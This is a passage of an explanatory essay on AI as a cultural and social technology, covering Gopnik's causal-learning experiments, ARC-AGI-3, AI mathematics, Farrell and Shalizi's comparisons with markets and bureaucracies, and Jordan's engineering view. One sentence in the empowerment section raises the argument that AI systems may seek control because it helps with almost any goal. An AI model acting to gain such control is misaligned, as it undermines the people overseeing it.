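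Adults who solved AND machines used 11.2 tests on average, compared with 9.6 for all adults. Those who failed probably stopped too soon. GPT-5 used 10.4 tests when it succeeded, so it explored about as efficiently as a successful adult.

The paper stresses that even strong models generally fell below "top human" performance. This group was six adults per rule, chosen because they answered perfectly, so a model could at best have tied with them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Its 24 trials per rule are weaker evidence than 24 different people would be, because they repeat six arrangements four times each. But the result is still evidence against the expectation that models can only repeat known associations, because no training text could have revealed which two objects worked in a given trial.

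The weaker models fit that expectation better. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every OR machine but only a third of the AND machines. *Separable Pathways* also cites BabyReasoningBench, a 2026 test by Dhole in which small language models improved with size but were still far from revising hypotheses flexibly.

Good experimenters also look for results that would prove them wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures whether models do this, using a version of the blicket task with more objects and a wider range of possibilities than the original. The model alternates between testing a set of objects and stating its current guess. The researchers compare how often it runs tests that conflict with its guess and how often it runs tests that agree with it. Someone who suspects objects 1 and 2 and keeps testing them together will see the machine light up every time, even if object 1 alone is enough.

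### Learning what one can control

Gopnik's group has also tried to explain why acting on the world teaches so much, using an idea from artificial life research called empowerment. A creature is empowered to the extent that varying its actions reliably varies what happens. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that seeking this kind of control goes together with learning causes. For example, someone who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches has gained control and learned a cause.

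The usual measure of empowerment is the mutual information between actions A and outcomes O, I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A). H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in advance, in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The paper's example is a lamp. A dimmer dial is more empowering than an on–off switch because it gives control over more levels of light. If each turn of the dial set the brightness at random, the dial would be less empowering than the switch.

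The measure avoids a known problem with rewarding machines for finding new information. A system with that reward can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because every moment is new. Static has a high H(O), but the system's actions don't affect it, so empowerment is zero.

Babies seem to enjoy this kind of control. In a 1979 study, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to the feet of infants as young as three months, who learned to kick to make the mobile move. They kept kicking even when they barely looked at it. In a 2023 experiment, infants alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gave them less movement to enjoy but showed them more clearly what their kicking did.

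Yiu and colleagues tested older children and adults with three imaginary machines that turn one star into another. The first always made a star of the same size. The second had large, medium and small slots, and made a star of the matching size. The third made stars of random size. If a person uses the three slots equally often, the second machine has an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and the other two have none.

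The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults to make an extra-small star. Only the second machine could do this reliably. About 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose its new slot, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Many participants applied the same pattern to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness.

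The results were less clear when the researchers asked which machine people would like to keep. Both adults and children preferred the second machine for work. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly over all three. The researchers suggest that children may be especially drawn to variety, or that their answers may be noisier. The formula also gives both the first and third machines a score of zero, although someone who needs a large star has good reason to prefer a machine that always makes one.

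This first experiment tested only people, so it doesn't directly measure how well current AI systems learn causes. The paper offers a target for building different systems. Engineers have already found that reinforcement-learning agents explore more effectively when rewarded for empowerment. But the paper acknowledges that no formal theory yet connects that kind of learning to building causal models. Rewarding agents for control over their surroundings would also require care. According to the agentic-risk argument, AI systems may gain control because it helps with almost any goal.

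### Visual analogies

Language models might do badly on physical problems because words leave out much of what a child sees. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) therefore tested models that accept images, using *KiVA*, a set of puzzles that show ordinary objects before and after a change. For example, a toy might turn green, double in size, rotate, flip over or be joined by a second toy.

Each puzzle has three steps. People and models first identify what kind of change happened, such as colour or number. Those that get this right then identify the exact change, such as "one object added". Finally, everyone sees a new object and chooses the picture that shows it after the same change. This last step is the analogy, and separating it from the other two shows where a failure occurs.

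The researchers tested 42 children aged 3 to 5, 250 adults and four models. The best model was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The models were good at the first step, and o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS beat the children at recognizing changes of colour and rotation. The models did worse at the second step and worse still at the third. The o1 model did worse than the children on number and reflection.

Even when given the correct description, the models failed to apply it to the new object for number, rotation and reflection. They could state a rule in words but not use it on a picture, which fits Gopnik's contrast between repeating a pattern and understanding it. However, the puzzles o1 did worst on were also the ones on which children made more mistakes and adults took longer. This similarity would be less expected if the model's difficulties came purely from a lack of physical experience.

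KiVA has a harder version for adults, with changes such as doubling the number of objects or rotating them by 45 degrees. None of the ten children who tried it did better than chance. The best model came close to adults only on colour.

### The gap with children

On blicket tests, one model now does at least as well as adults. No children took the nexiom test, and children may be better than adults at AND rules, but GPT-5 was right in 92% of its AND trials, so children could not do much better.

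The other gaps are harder to judge. GPT-4's score was already within the margin of error of the children's in the tool study, and models have improved on most kinds of test since then. The strongest models of 2026 would probably match the children, but this is an inference. KiVA found a clearer gap, but the models it tested are now almost two years old or older.

Gopnik had not softened her view by 2026. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told her Los Angeles audience that four-year-olds are extremely good at thinking of something new, and added, "Grownups, not so good. Large models, terrible." That is hard to reconcile with the blicket results for GPT-5 that she published with Samiei that year. A better argument for her view is that none of these tests measures whether a learner can find a problem. An adult invents the problem, supplies the objects and tells the learner that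 there is something to find, whereas the four-year-old who wondered why the clock was so high up found his own problem.

### What would change Gopnik's mind

In the same talk, Gopnik said she would reconsider if a system were to explore the actual external world by itself and "change what it thought based on its exploration". She said this would be closer to the intelligence of a two-year-old.

In October 2025 she had told Cowen that she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something about the world that nobody around them knew. Cowen replied that they already did so in biology. This condition is about the result, while the first is about the process, so a system could meet one without the other. For example, a model that never left a data centre might suggest an experiment that uncovers something new when a laboratory runs it.

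#### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of the games, while the best AI system scored 0.50%.

The scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup. The score takes account of how many actions a system needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of games it finished.

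On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. This harness used OpenAI's features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game. The foundation considers 62.7% the fair score to compare with other models. The difference suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what had already happened, which is part of learning from experience.

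ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence against the view that these systems cannot learn from their own actions. The scored games are not public, so a model cannot repeat a solution it has read. It has to act, see what changes and try something else.

The games still differ from the physical world in ways that matter to Gopnik. Programmers wrote the rules, so every game has a solution that people have already found. The player also receives the game's exact state, whereas a child with a spoon and an avocado has to work out what happened from what she sees and feels. The foundation chooses the game and sets winning as the goal. The results meet the part of Gopnik's condition about revising beliefs, though only within a game, and they don't meet the parts about the physical world and undirected exploration.

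#### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have also improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026. Open problems are a better test of discovery because nobody knows the answers yet, whereas the people who set the FrontierMath problems did.

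In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some of them. They include a result about where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros, and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

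Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Mathematicians will need a long time to read all 722.

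Even so, the checked results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models are not innovators. If a proof settles an open question, the answer was not in the training text. The model may only have combined known methods, but mathematicians do this too, and the line between interpolation and extrapolation is no clearer here than it was for the taller ladder.

The results are much weaker evidence that models can make discoveries about the physical world. A proof needs no observation, and a program can reject a faulty step at once. A biologist with a wrong idea about a cell has to wait for an experiment, which may be slow, expensive and ambiguous. Mathematics is therefore unusually well suited to training on checked results, and success in it does not show that the same method would work where checking is hard.

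#### The enzyme dispute

Biology would be a more direct test of Gopnik's condition. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, so a new system of them would be a discovery about the physical world.

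The New York Times examined the claim in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of what Claude produced may have come from the group.

The disagreement is about the distinction Gopnik draws. If the Copenhagen findings contained the main idea, Claude passed on knowledge from one group of scientists to another, as a library or a well-read colleague might. If Claude supplied a step that the Copenhagen group did not have, it contributed to the discovery even if it relied on their data, just as scientists often rely on other people's data.

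Outsiders could settle much of this with a record of what the group told Claude, what Claude proposed and when, and which proposals came before the laboratory results that confirmed them. Such a record might show that Claude suggested an experiment that revealed something new, which was the condition Gopnik gave Cowen. To meet her 2026 condition, Claude would also have had to choose what to investigate and gather the evidence itself.

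## Large models compared with markets, bureaucracies and print

A library helps readers find existing text, while a chatbot also produces new text, such as a cover letter for one applicant and one job. Farrell and colleagues therefore extended Gopnik's comparison with print and libraries in their 2025 article in Science, arguing that a large model is a social technology as well as a cultural one. They write that a job-seeker who asks a chatbot for a cover letter enters a relationship with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's replies.

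Markets and bureaucracies connect strangers in a similar way. Someone who buys a loaf of bread deals indirectly with farmers and millers, but sees only the price. The authors group prices, election results, official statistics and large models together because each condenses what many people know or want into a form that others can use. They call these summaries lossy, meaning incomplete, selective and impossible to reverse.

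### How a price summarizes a market

The authors take their account of prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that people can trade sensibly without understanding the whole economy. In an invented example, six buyers each want one sack of wheat, and the most they would pay is $12, $10, $9, $8, $5 and $4. Six sellers have one sack each, and the least they would accept is $2, $4, $5, $6, $9 and $11. At $7, four buyers want to buy and four sellers want to sell, so the market balances at a single public price that summarizes the twelve private limits.

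Nobody can tell from that price alone what each buyer would pay, what each seller would accept, or how trade would change if costs rose. In another town, four buyers would pay up to $8 and two would pay only $1, while four sellers would accept $6 and two want $20. A price of $7 balances this market too, again with four sales. If a flood then adds $3 to every seller's costs, the two towns respond differently, even though both started at $7. The first town still has three sales, at about $8.50. In the second, trade stops because the cheapest sack now costs $9 and nobody will pay more than $8.

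The price is still very useful. The buyer in the first town who would have paid $8 stops buying after the flood, without having to know about it. Hayek admired how little information buyers need. Farrell and colleagues put more weight on what such summaries leave out. Prices may not reflect the harm from carbon emissions, for example, unless a government adds it with a carbon tax. Farrell and colleagues also cite the writer Dan Davies on the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building up.

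### Bureaucracies as information processors

For bureaucracy, the authors draw on the anthropologist James Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* that governments manage complex societies by sorting people and things into standard categories. For example, a land register records a field's owner and size, but not which corner floods in spring. Farrell writes in *High Modernism made our world* that Scott was an anarchist who preferred the knowledge that people build up about their own land and weather, and about living together in tolerable peace.

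Herbert Simon, an economist, political scientist and AI pioneer, provides the theory that links these cases. He argued that the world is too complicated for people's limited powers of calculation, so they settle for solutions that are good enough and rely on institutions to do much of their information processing. In a passage Farrell quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Simon called business organizations and other hierarchies "vast distributed computers".

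Shalizi retells in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* how Simon once built such a computer out of people. By January 1956 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had designed a program to prove theorems in logic, but their electronic computer had not arrived. They wrote the program's rules on index cards and handed them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program whenever another part called for it, and together they proved the theorems. Newell and Simon preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", and Shalizi thinks that name would have produced fewer myths.

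The story shows that a group of people can carry out a program, but not that every program resembles an institution. Comparing large models to institutions therefore requires a separate argument.

### A language model as a summary of text

Farrell and colleagues call large models "lossy JPEGs" of their training data, a comparison they take from the writer Ted Chiang. A JPEG takes up less space than the original picture because compression discards fine detail and keeps the broad pattern. A language model similarly keeps the common patterns of an enormous body of text.

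Some of the loss comes from smoothing, the averaging across similar passages. Shalizi likens it to partial pooling, a statistical method that blends the evidence about one group with the evidence about everyone. Suppose 30% of all letters end with "Yours faithfully". Nurses use the phrase in 400 of their 1,000 letters, and lighthouse keepers use it in both of their two available letters. A simple pooling rule adds 20 imaginary letters to each group at the general rate, so six of them end with the phrase.

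- For nurses, the estimate is (400 + 6) / (1,000 + 20), or about 40%.
- For lighthouse keepers, it is (2 + 6) / (2 + 20), or about 36%.

The summary keeps the nurses' habit almost exactly but lowers the lighthouse keepers' rate from 100% to near the general rate. This caution is sensible because two letters prove little, but if keepers do always end their letters this way, the summary has lost that fact. Large models learn how much to blend instead of following a fixed rule, but they also handle common cases better than rare ones. Larger models can store more of the rare cases, which reduces the loss but does not eliminate it.

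A model's output is in one respect easier to trace back to its sources than a price is. Shalizi points to influence functions, a method for estimating how much each training document affected a particular output. The method requires access to both the model and its training text, which for the leading commercial models normally only the developer has.

Shalizi also explains how such a summary could make people more capable without being intelligent itself. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and hands down. Barzun's example of intellect is the alphabet, which can be learned by millions of people who could never have invented it. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture, such as the fixed layout of a scientific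 paper, and can supply them to people who never learned them.

### Where the match fails

Large models cannot change with every trade, as market prices can. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge in *AI as Social Technology* that the leading language models cost so much to train that developers update them only at long intervals. But developers can change a model's hidden instructions quickly, and they can retrain the cheaper models behind advertising and social media much more often.

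A price also changes what people do. When wheat rises to $8.50, farmers elsewhere have a reason to bring more of it, which eases the shortage. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the people who know better seldom hear about it, and they earn nothing by correcting it. Traders also risk their own money on what they believe, while someone who writes a falsehood risks very little. The lack of such incentives is a serious gap in the comparison, and Jordan wants engineers to build them into AI systems.

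William Cullerne Bown, a critic of the Science article, objects that markets yield a single number and elections pick a winner, while language models do neither. He accepts that the models are a cultural technology but not that they are a social one. Farrell replies that bureaucracies create classification systems that people can use for many tasks. A census category, for instance, might help one official plan schools and another set taxes. This reply defends the comparison with bureaucracy well, but it leaves the comparison with markets looser than the article suggests.

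Unlike markets, language models also respond to instructions in plain language. *AI as Social Technology* describes it as new and astonishing that people can now use a summary of entire bodies of culture by typing ordinary sentences. A bureaucracy does act on written instructions, but only because it consists of people who can interpret, question or refuse an order. The institution most like a chatbot in this respect therefore has agents inside it. A model that runs commands on a computer now does some of the work of officials, as well as the work of the categories they use.

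Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that "scaling will not change this". By scaling they meant using more data and computing power with the current designs. Developers have since gone beyond scaling by training models on task results and connecting them to tools, and some of these models have worked out how unfamiliar machines and games operate by interacting with them. The prediction may be right about scaling alone, but it has little bearing on the systems that companies now build.

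Farrell and Shalizi had a partial reply by May 2026. They argue that developers train language models with optimizers, which are procedures that push a score as high as they can, but that the trained models are not optimizers themselves. They cite work by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the claim that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, and that scaling does not easily fix this. They also expect that anything close to artificial general intelligence would still be lossy. These points cast doubt on a machine that pursues one goal with perfect consistency, but they don't rule out a machine that acts, since people also act on incomplete summaries, often inconsistently.

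### Sameness, payment and power

Farrell and colleagues ask how earlier technologies changed society and whether large models might do the same. They report no experiments on the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also look to the past, but they compare AI to general technologies such as electricity, which spread slowly. Farrell is more sympathetic to their view than to forecasts of superhuman AI, but complains that they offer few specific arguments about what the social effects will be.

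"Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" asks whether these models will make culture more uniform or more varied. The sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life deadeningly uniform, whereas John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Weber's fear might apply to large models, since a million people who use the same model to write letters may all drift towards its averages. But a model also contains many more points of view than any one person knows. The paper suggests building groups of different models that debate one another, and using models to find gaps between fields of research. The outcome depends partly on design, and companies have mostly trained models to be helpful assistants that repeat routine information.

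Cultural technologies also create a conflict between the people who produce information and the people who distribute it. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers gain from getting writing cheaply and writers gain from cheap distribution. The authors think cheap digital copying has already made this conflict acute for local newspapers and academic journals. Large models could make it worse because a few companies own them and can process all the available information at once. For example, someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot may never visit the website of the cook who wrote it. If the cook stops publishing recipes, the next model has less to learn from.

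The authors expect power to move towards those who can make full use of the models and away from those who supply the data or have the models used on them. *AI as Social Technology* uses an example from the historian William Cronon to show how a summary can shift power. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. This helped trade, but it helped the owners of the grain elevators, where the wheat was stored, most of all.

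Suppose, using invented numbers, that the top grade of wheat requires a quality score of 80 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for $0.80. One farmer brings 100 bushels that score 90, and another brings 100 that score 70. The elevator owner pays them $180 in total, mixes the wheat so that it averages 80, and sells it all as top grade for $200. The extra $20 comes entirely from the way the grades summarize quality.

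Chicago's farmers felt they were being robbed but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have even more trouble explaining what AI does to them. A farmer could read the definition of a grade, but researchers often cannot say what a large model has kept or discarded.

### Large models in government

Farrell and Shalizi develop the argument most fully for government bureaucracy. They dispute the idea that AI could replace officials and carry out a leader's orders without distortion. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether firing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026.

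Their main objection is that officials have to balance goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A computer could maximize a score such as a × stimulus + b × relief, but someone would first have to choose a and b, and that choice is the political question. A language model can suggest an answer, but they argue that there is no agreed way to measure whether it is right.

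They also doubt that AI would let rulers know everything their subordinates do. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial leaders by figures such as economic growth, and the provincial leaders have learned to manipulate the figures. If senior officials relied on a language model's reports, their subordinates could manipulate the documents the model uses. The scholars accept that AI might still strengthen central control. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

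The Berkeley scholars find some uses more promising, such as translating between the jargons of the US armed services. The branches use different terms for the same things, which can cause serious failures when they work together, and language models are very good at this kind of translation. But the translation can lose a real distinction when two branches use different words because they work differently.

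Governments could also use models to summarize public comments. The political scientist Daniel Berliner warned in 2024 that such software finds broad patterns well but tends to miss what is rare and unexpected. If 9,000 of 10,000 comments on a new road complained about noise, a summary might leave out the one from an engineer who noticed that the drains would flood a school. Researchers could test whether newer models still have this weakness by planting such a comment and checking whether the summary includes it.

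Marion Fourcade, a Berkeley sociologist, began publishing on this theme before the Science article. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine learning combines the logic of bureaucracies and markets. It classifies people as a bureaucracy does, though into very different categories, and allocates things as a market does, though its feedback works differently from prices.

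In 2024 Farrell and Fourcade wrote in The Economist that language models are well suited to the rituals of organizations, such as mandatory statements and end-of-year reports. Farrell, in *There's a killer app for Large Language Models*, describes a friend who spent hours on a thoughtful diversity statement and then had ChatGPT write another. The friend submitted the one they had written themselves, but suspected that the employer would have preferred ChatGPT's bland version. Farrell and Fourcade worry most about rituals that involve judgement. An employee may accept a harsh review from a manager who has agonized over it, but not from one who handed the job to software. Their evidence is mostly anecdotal, but a review could lose its authority in this way even if it were accurate.

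### Farrell's four perspectives

People who agree that large models are cultural technologies can still disagree about what culture is. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies*, distinguishes four perspectives. He admits a bias towards Gopnik's, but asks when each is useful rather than which is right.

Gopnik sees culture mainly as a store of useful knowledge about the world, which people have gained by experimenting and models help to pass on. Interactionists, who follow the French anthropologist Dan Sperber, pay more attention to what human minds do with culture. For example, a story loses its awkward parts as it passes from person to person, because people reshape it to fit what they expect. In their view, the effects of large models would depend largely on how people interpret the text the models produce.

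Extracts in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) cover the other two. In *Language Machines*, the literary theorist Leif Weatherby treats language as a system whose most important properties do not depend on the world it describes or on speakers' intentions. This challenges Gopnik, because a model's lack of contact with the world would no longer be its main defect. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play. Farrell found this persuasive partly because he first encountered language models through *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that kept losing track of its story.

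In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell later added humanism, whose supporters object that models replace human culture with something alien. He explores this through the singers whom the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could perform many long epics without memorizing them word for word because they rebuilt each one from stock scenes and phrases. Language models also recombine stock material, and Farrell suspects this helps explain their skill at programming and competition mathematics.

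Farrell thinks a model resembles the tradition that a singer draws on, not the singer, who performs for an audience and shortens the tale when people grow restless. This distinction is less clear for a chatbot, which will also shorten a story when a user complains. Farrell calls such responsiveness "apparent" because no human relationship lies behind it, so his distinction rests on who is performing, not on how well the performance adapts.

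### Choosing the comparison

Anyone who argues from history can choose the cases that suit them. Bown raised a version of this objection, complaining that the Science article relied on Scott, whom he finds unpersuasive. Farrell answered that he and his co-authors wanted to place language models within existing debates more than to take a side, and that leaving out Scott would have been odd when so many writers on technology discuss him.

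The reply explains why Scott is there, but the choice of comparisons still affects the conclusion. People often talk about markets, bureaucracies and print as if these systems had minds, which they don't. Someone who compared AI with hired soldiers or working animals would have drawn different lessons. Farrell and Shalizi made a more frightening comparison in The Economist in 2023, when they likened markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters.

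*AI as Social Technology* declines to test its approach against forecasts of artificial general intelligence, on the grounds that a detailed description is always more likely to be accurate than a simple argument, so a test would "load the dice heavily in our favor". The comparisons with markets, bureaucracies and print are therefore more useful for suggesting what researchers should look for than for predicting what AI systems will do.

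### Rules and institutions

Societies built institutions to manage the effects of earlier technologies. Farrell and colleagues note that print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, while markets acquired deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Libel law makes publishers answer for false statements that damage someone's reputation. Deposit insurance guarantees people's savings, so that a rumour about a bank does not send every customer to withdraw money. People inside and outside the industries had to fight for these institutions, which worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

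Gopnik wants new laws for AI. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she told a Los Angeles audience that even a new hot-dog stand has to satisfy many rules before opening, and that regulation has to come through the legislative process. She wants payment for creators, rules like those on libel and liability to settle who is responsible for misinformation, and action on the concentration of power in a few companies.

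These are aims more than detailed proposals. A law on payment would need a way to measure what each writer contributed. Influence functions might help, but outsiders could not check the results unless the law also gave an auditor access to the model and its training text. A libel rule would have to specify whether the developer, the company that runs the chatbot or the user counts as the publisher of a false accusation.

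Several audience members worried that Gopnik was underestimating the risks of AI in life-and-death decisions. She replied that she did not mean to minimize the stakes. Libel law would not help much with such decisions, because courts apply it after the harm. The rules for a hot-dog stand are a better guide, because the owner has to meet them before selling anything.

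## Jordan's case for treating AI as an engineering discipline

Inspectors can enforce rules on a product before it goes on sale only if they have something to measure it against. A building inspector can reject the plan for a roof because engineers know how to calculate the load it will bear. In a 2018 essay on Medium, Jordan argued that nobody yet had comparable knowledge about systems that combine data, software and people, and that the field should make acquiring it a central aim.

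### The prenatal scan

About fourteen years before Jordan wrote the essay, he and his pregnant wife went for an ultrasound. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) reprints his account. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the foetus's heart, called them markers for Down syndrome and put the risk at one in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, could tell the couple for certain, but it killed the foetus in roughly one case in 300.

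Jordan looked up where the numbers came from. A British study had shown a decade earlier that the spots, which are deposits of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. But the machine in the couple's hospital had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and he decided the spots were probably noise in the image. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had started to rise a few years earlier, when the new machine arrived. The couple refused the procedure, and their daughter was born healthy.

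A sharper scanner can make a sound statistic misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 40,000 pregnancies involve Down syndrome. The old scanner shows spots in 50 of those 100 and in 950 of the others, so a woman whose scan shows spots has a risk of 50 in 1,000, or one in 20. The new scanner shows spots in the same 1,000 pregnancies, but also picks up harmless specks in 4,000 more that are healthy. The risk is now 50 in 5,000, or one in 100, but the geneticist still quotes one in 20. If every woman with spots chooses amniocentesis, the procedure ends about 17 pregnancies instead of three and finds no additional cases.

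Everyone in the story did their own job competently. The British researchers had found a real pattern, the new scanner produced better pictures, and the geneticist quoted a published figure. The mistake was to use the figure in a new setting without a record of the conditions that made it true. Database researchers call this kind of information provenance, which covers where data came from, what people concluded from it, and whether the conclusion still applies.

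Jordan estimated that many thousands of people around the world received the same diagnosis that day and that some babies died needlessly as a result. He did not show his calculation, and one family's experience cannot establish how common the error was. A machine that perfectly imitated the geneticist would have made the same error.

Jordan still thinks the problem is unsolved. He told Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2026 that a patient who learns that the survival figures for an operation are ten years old should become less certain of them. He thinks data should always carry a tag with its age, and software should widen its uncertainty estimates as the data gets older.

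### Imitation, augmentation and infrastructure

Jordan divides what people call AI into three projects. Human-imitative AI is the attempt to build machines that think like people. Intelligence augmentation uses computing and data to extend what people can do, as when a search engine extends their memory or translation software lets them talk to more people. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of computers, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer or more useful. His main example is a health system that connects doctors, medical devices, laboratory results and published research, and tracks where each piece of information came from. The hospital that scanned his wife lacked that kind of infrastructure.

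These projects have different origins. In *What is AI?*, a debate that the website AIhub published in 2021, Jordan traced augmentation to Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. He compared infrastructure to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and feedback in machines and living things. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for a rival programme that aimed to put human thought into a computer. Jordan thinks Wiener's agenda eventually prevailed, but under the term McCarthy had coined.

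In the essay, Jordan argues that success at imitating people is neither sufficient nor necessary for the other two projects. He uses self-driving cars to show why it is not sufficient: replacing each human driver with an equally good artificial one would leave the roads full of vehicles that do not coordinate. He expected a good transport system to look more like air-traffic control, though far more complex. In 2021 he added that if each plane decided independently where to fly, the result would probably be chaos.

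Jordan uses history to argue that engineers do not need to imitate human intelligence to build useful systems. Civil engineers did not start by trying to build an artificial bricklayer, and chemical engineers did not build an artificial chemist to design their factories. He also told Machine Learning Street Talk about visiting Amazon in about 2000, when the company was using random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, to forecast such things as whether a ship would be late in the Indian Ocean. Nobody could follow the whole calculation, and no part of it imitated a human planner, but Amazon could build its supply chain around the forecasts.

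Jordan makes a similar point about backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each number in a neural network. Control theorists had the mathematics in the 1960s, when engineers used it for rockets. The psychologist David Rumelhart, whom Jordan knew well, reinvented it in the 1980s while trying to model the mind. Jordan's opponent in the AIhub debate, the Rutgers psychologist Stephen José Hanson, replied that Rumelhart had come to it from a completely different direction, and that Geoffrey Hinton and others had then scaled it up. Inventing backpropagation may not have required imitating the brain, but it became so important largely because of people who wanted to do that.

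### Building before the principles exist

Jordan compares today's large systems for prediction and decision to the buildings and bridges people put up long before civil engineering existed. Those builders had materials and rules of thumb but no way to calculate whether a new design would hold, so some structures stood for centuries and others fell without warning. Jordan thinks the people building today's systems likewise have useful parts, such as statistical models and fast computers, but no principles for putting them together safely.

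The comparison may understate the problem, because the unnecessary amniocenteses were harder to notice and investigate than a collapsed bridge. Each one looked like a reasonable precaution, and the geneticist noticed only that diagnoses had gone up.

By 2026 Jordan was comparing AI mostly with chemical and electrical engineering. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a chemical engineer of the 1940s could have thrown materials together to see what worked, but that this would have caused "a lot of explosions" and left many plants losing money. Earlier engineering fields had thinkers and founding equations, such as Maxwell's for electricity and magnetism or Newton's for motion, but he thinks AI has no equivalent, only clever programmers with good intuitions.

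Those fields also learned to build from standard parts whose combined behaviour an engineer can predict. Chemical engineers assemble plants from operations such as distillation and filtration, each with its own equations. A 100-ohm resistor and a 200-ohm resistor in series give 300 ohms, whoever made them. Nobody has such a rule for language models. If a bank uses a model for ten steps in a row, and tests show that the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the bank can't calculate from that figure how often the model will get all ten right.

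- If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases.
- If the same difficult cases cause every error, the figure is 95%.
- If no two errors ever fall on the same case, it is 50%.

The bank has to test the whole chain to learn which figure applies, and may have to test it again when the developer updates the model.

Developers can forecast quite well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power, and Jordan acknowledges that neural networks scale very nicely. But the bank can't tell from a forecast of average error which customers the model will misjudge.

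The historical comparison also has limits. When Hanson summarized Jordan as wanting engineering to grow out of a finished science, Jordan replied that people built chemical factories before they had worked out all the science, and sometimes learned by failing. So the lack of founding equations is a reason to limit how much depends on a system until engineers know when it fails, but it is not by itself a reason to stop building.

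Jordan also doubts that engineers need to understand what happens inside a neural network. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that if a bank's program refused someone a loan, a diagram of the program's internal circuits would be useless to them. He would instead show them about 50 people whom the program treats as similar, some of whom got loans, so that they could see what to change. This comparison would be easy to build and use, but it shows how the applicant differs from people who got loans, which may not be why the program refused them. If the successful applicants mostly had higher incomes and lived in a different district, the applicant couldn't tell from the comparison which difference mattered.

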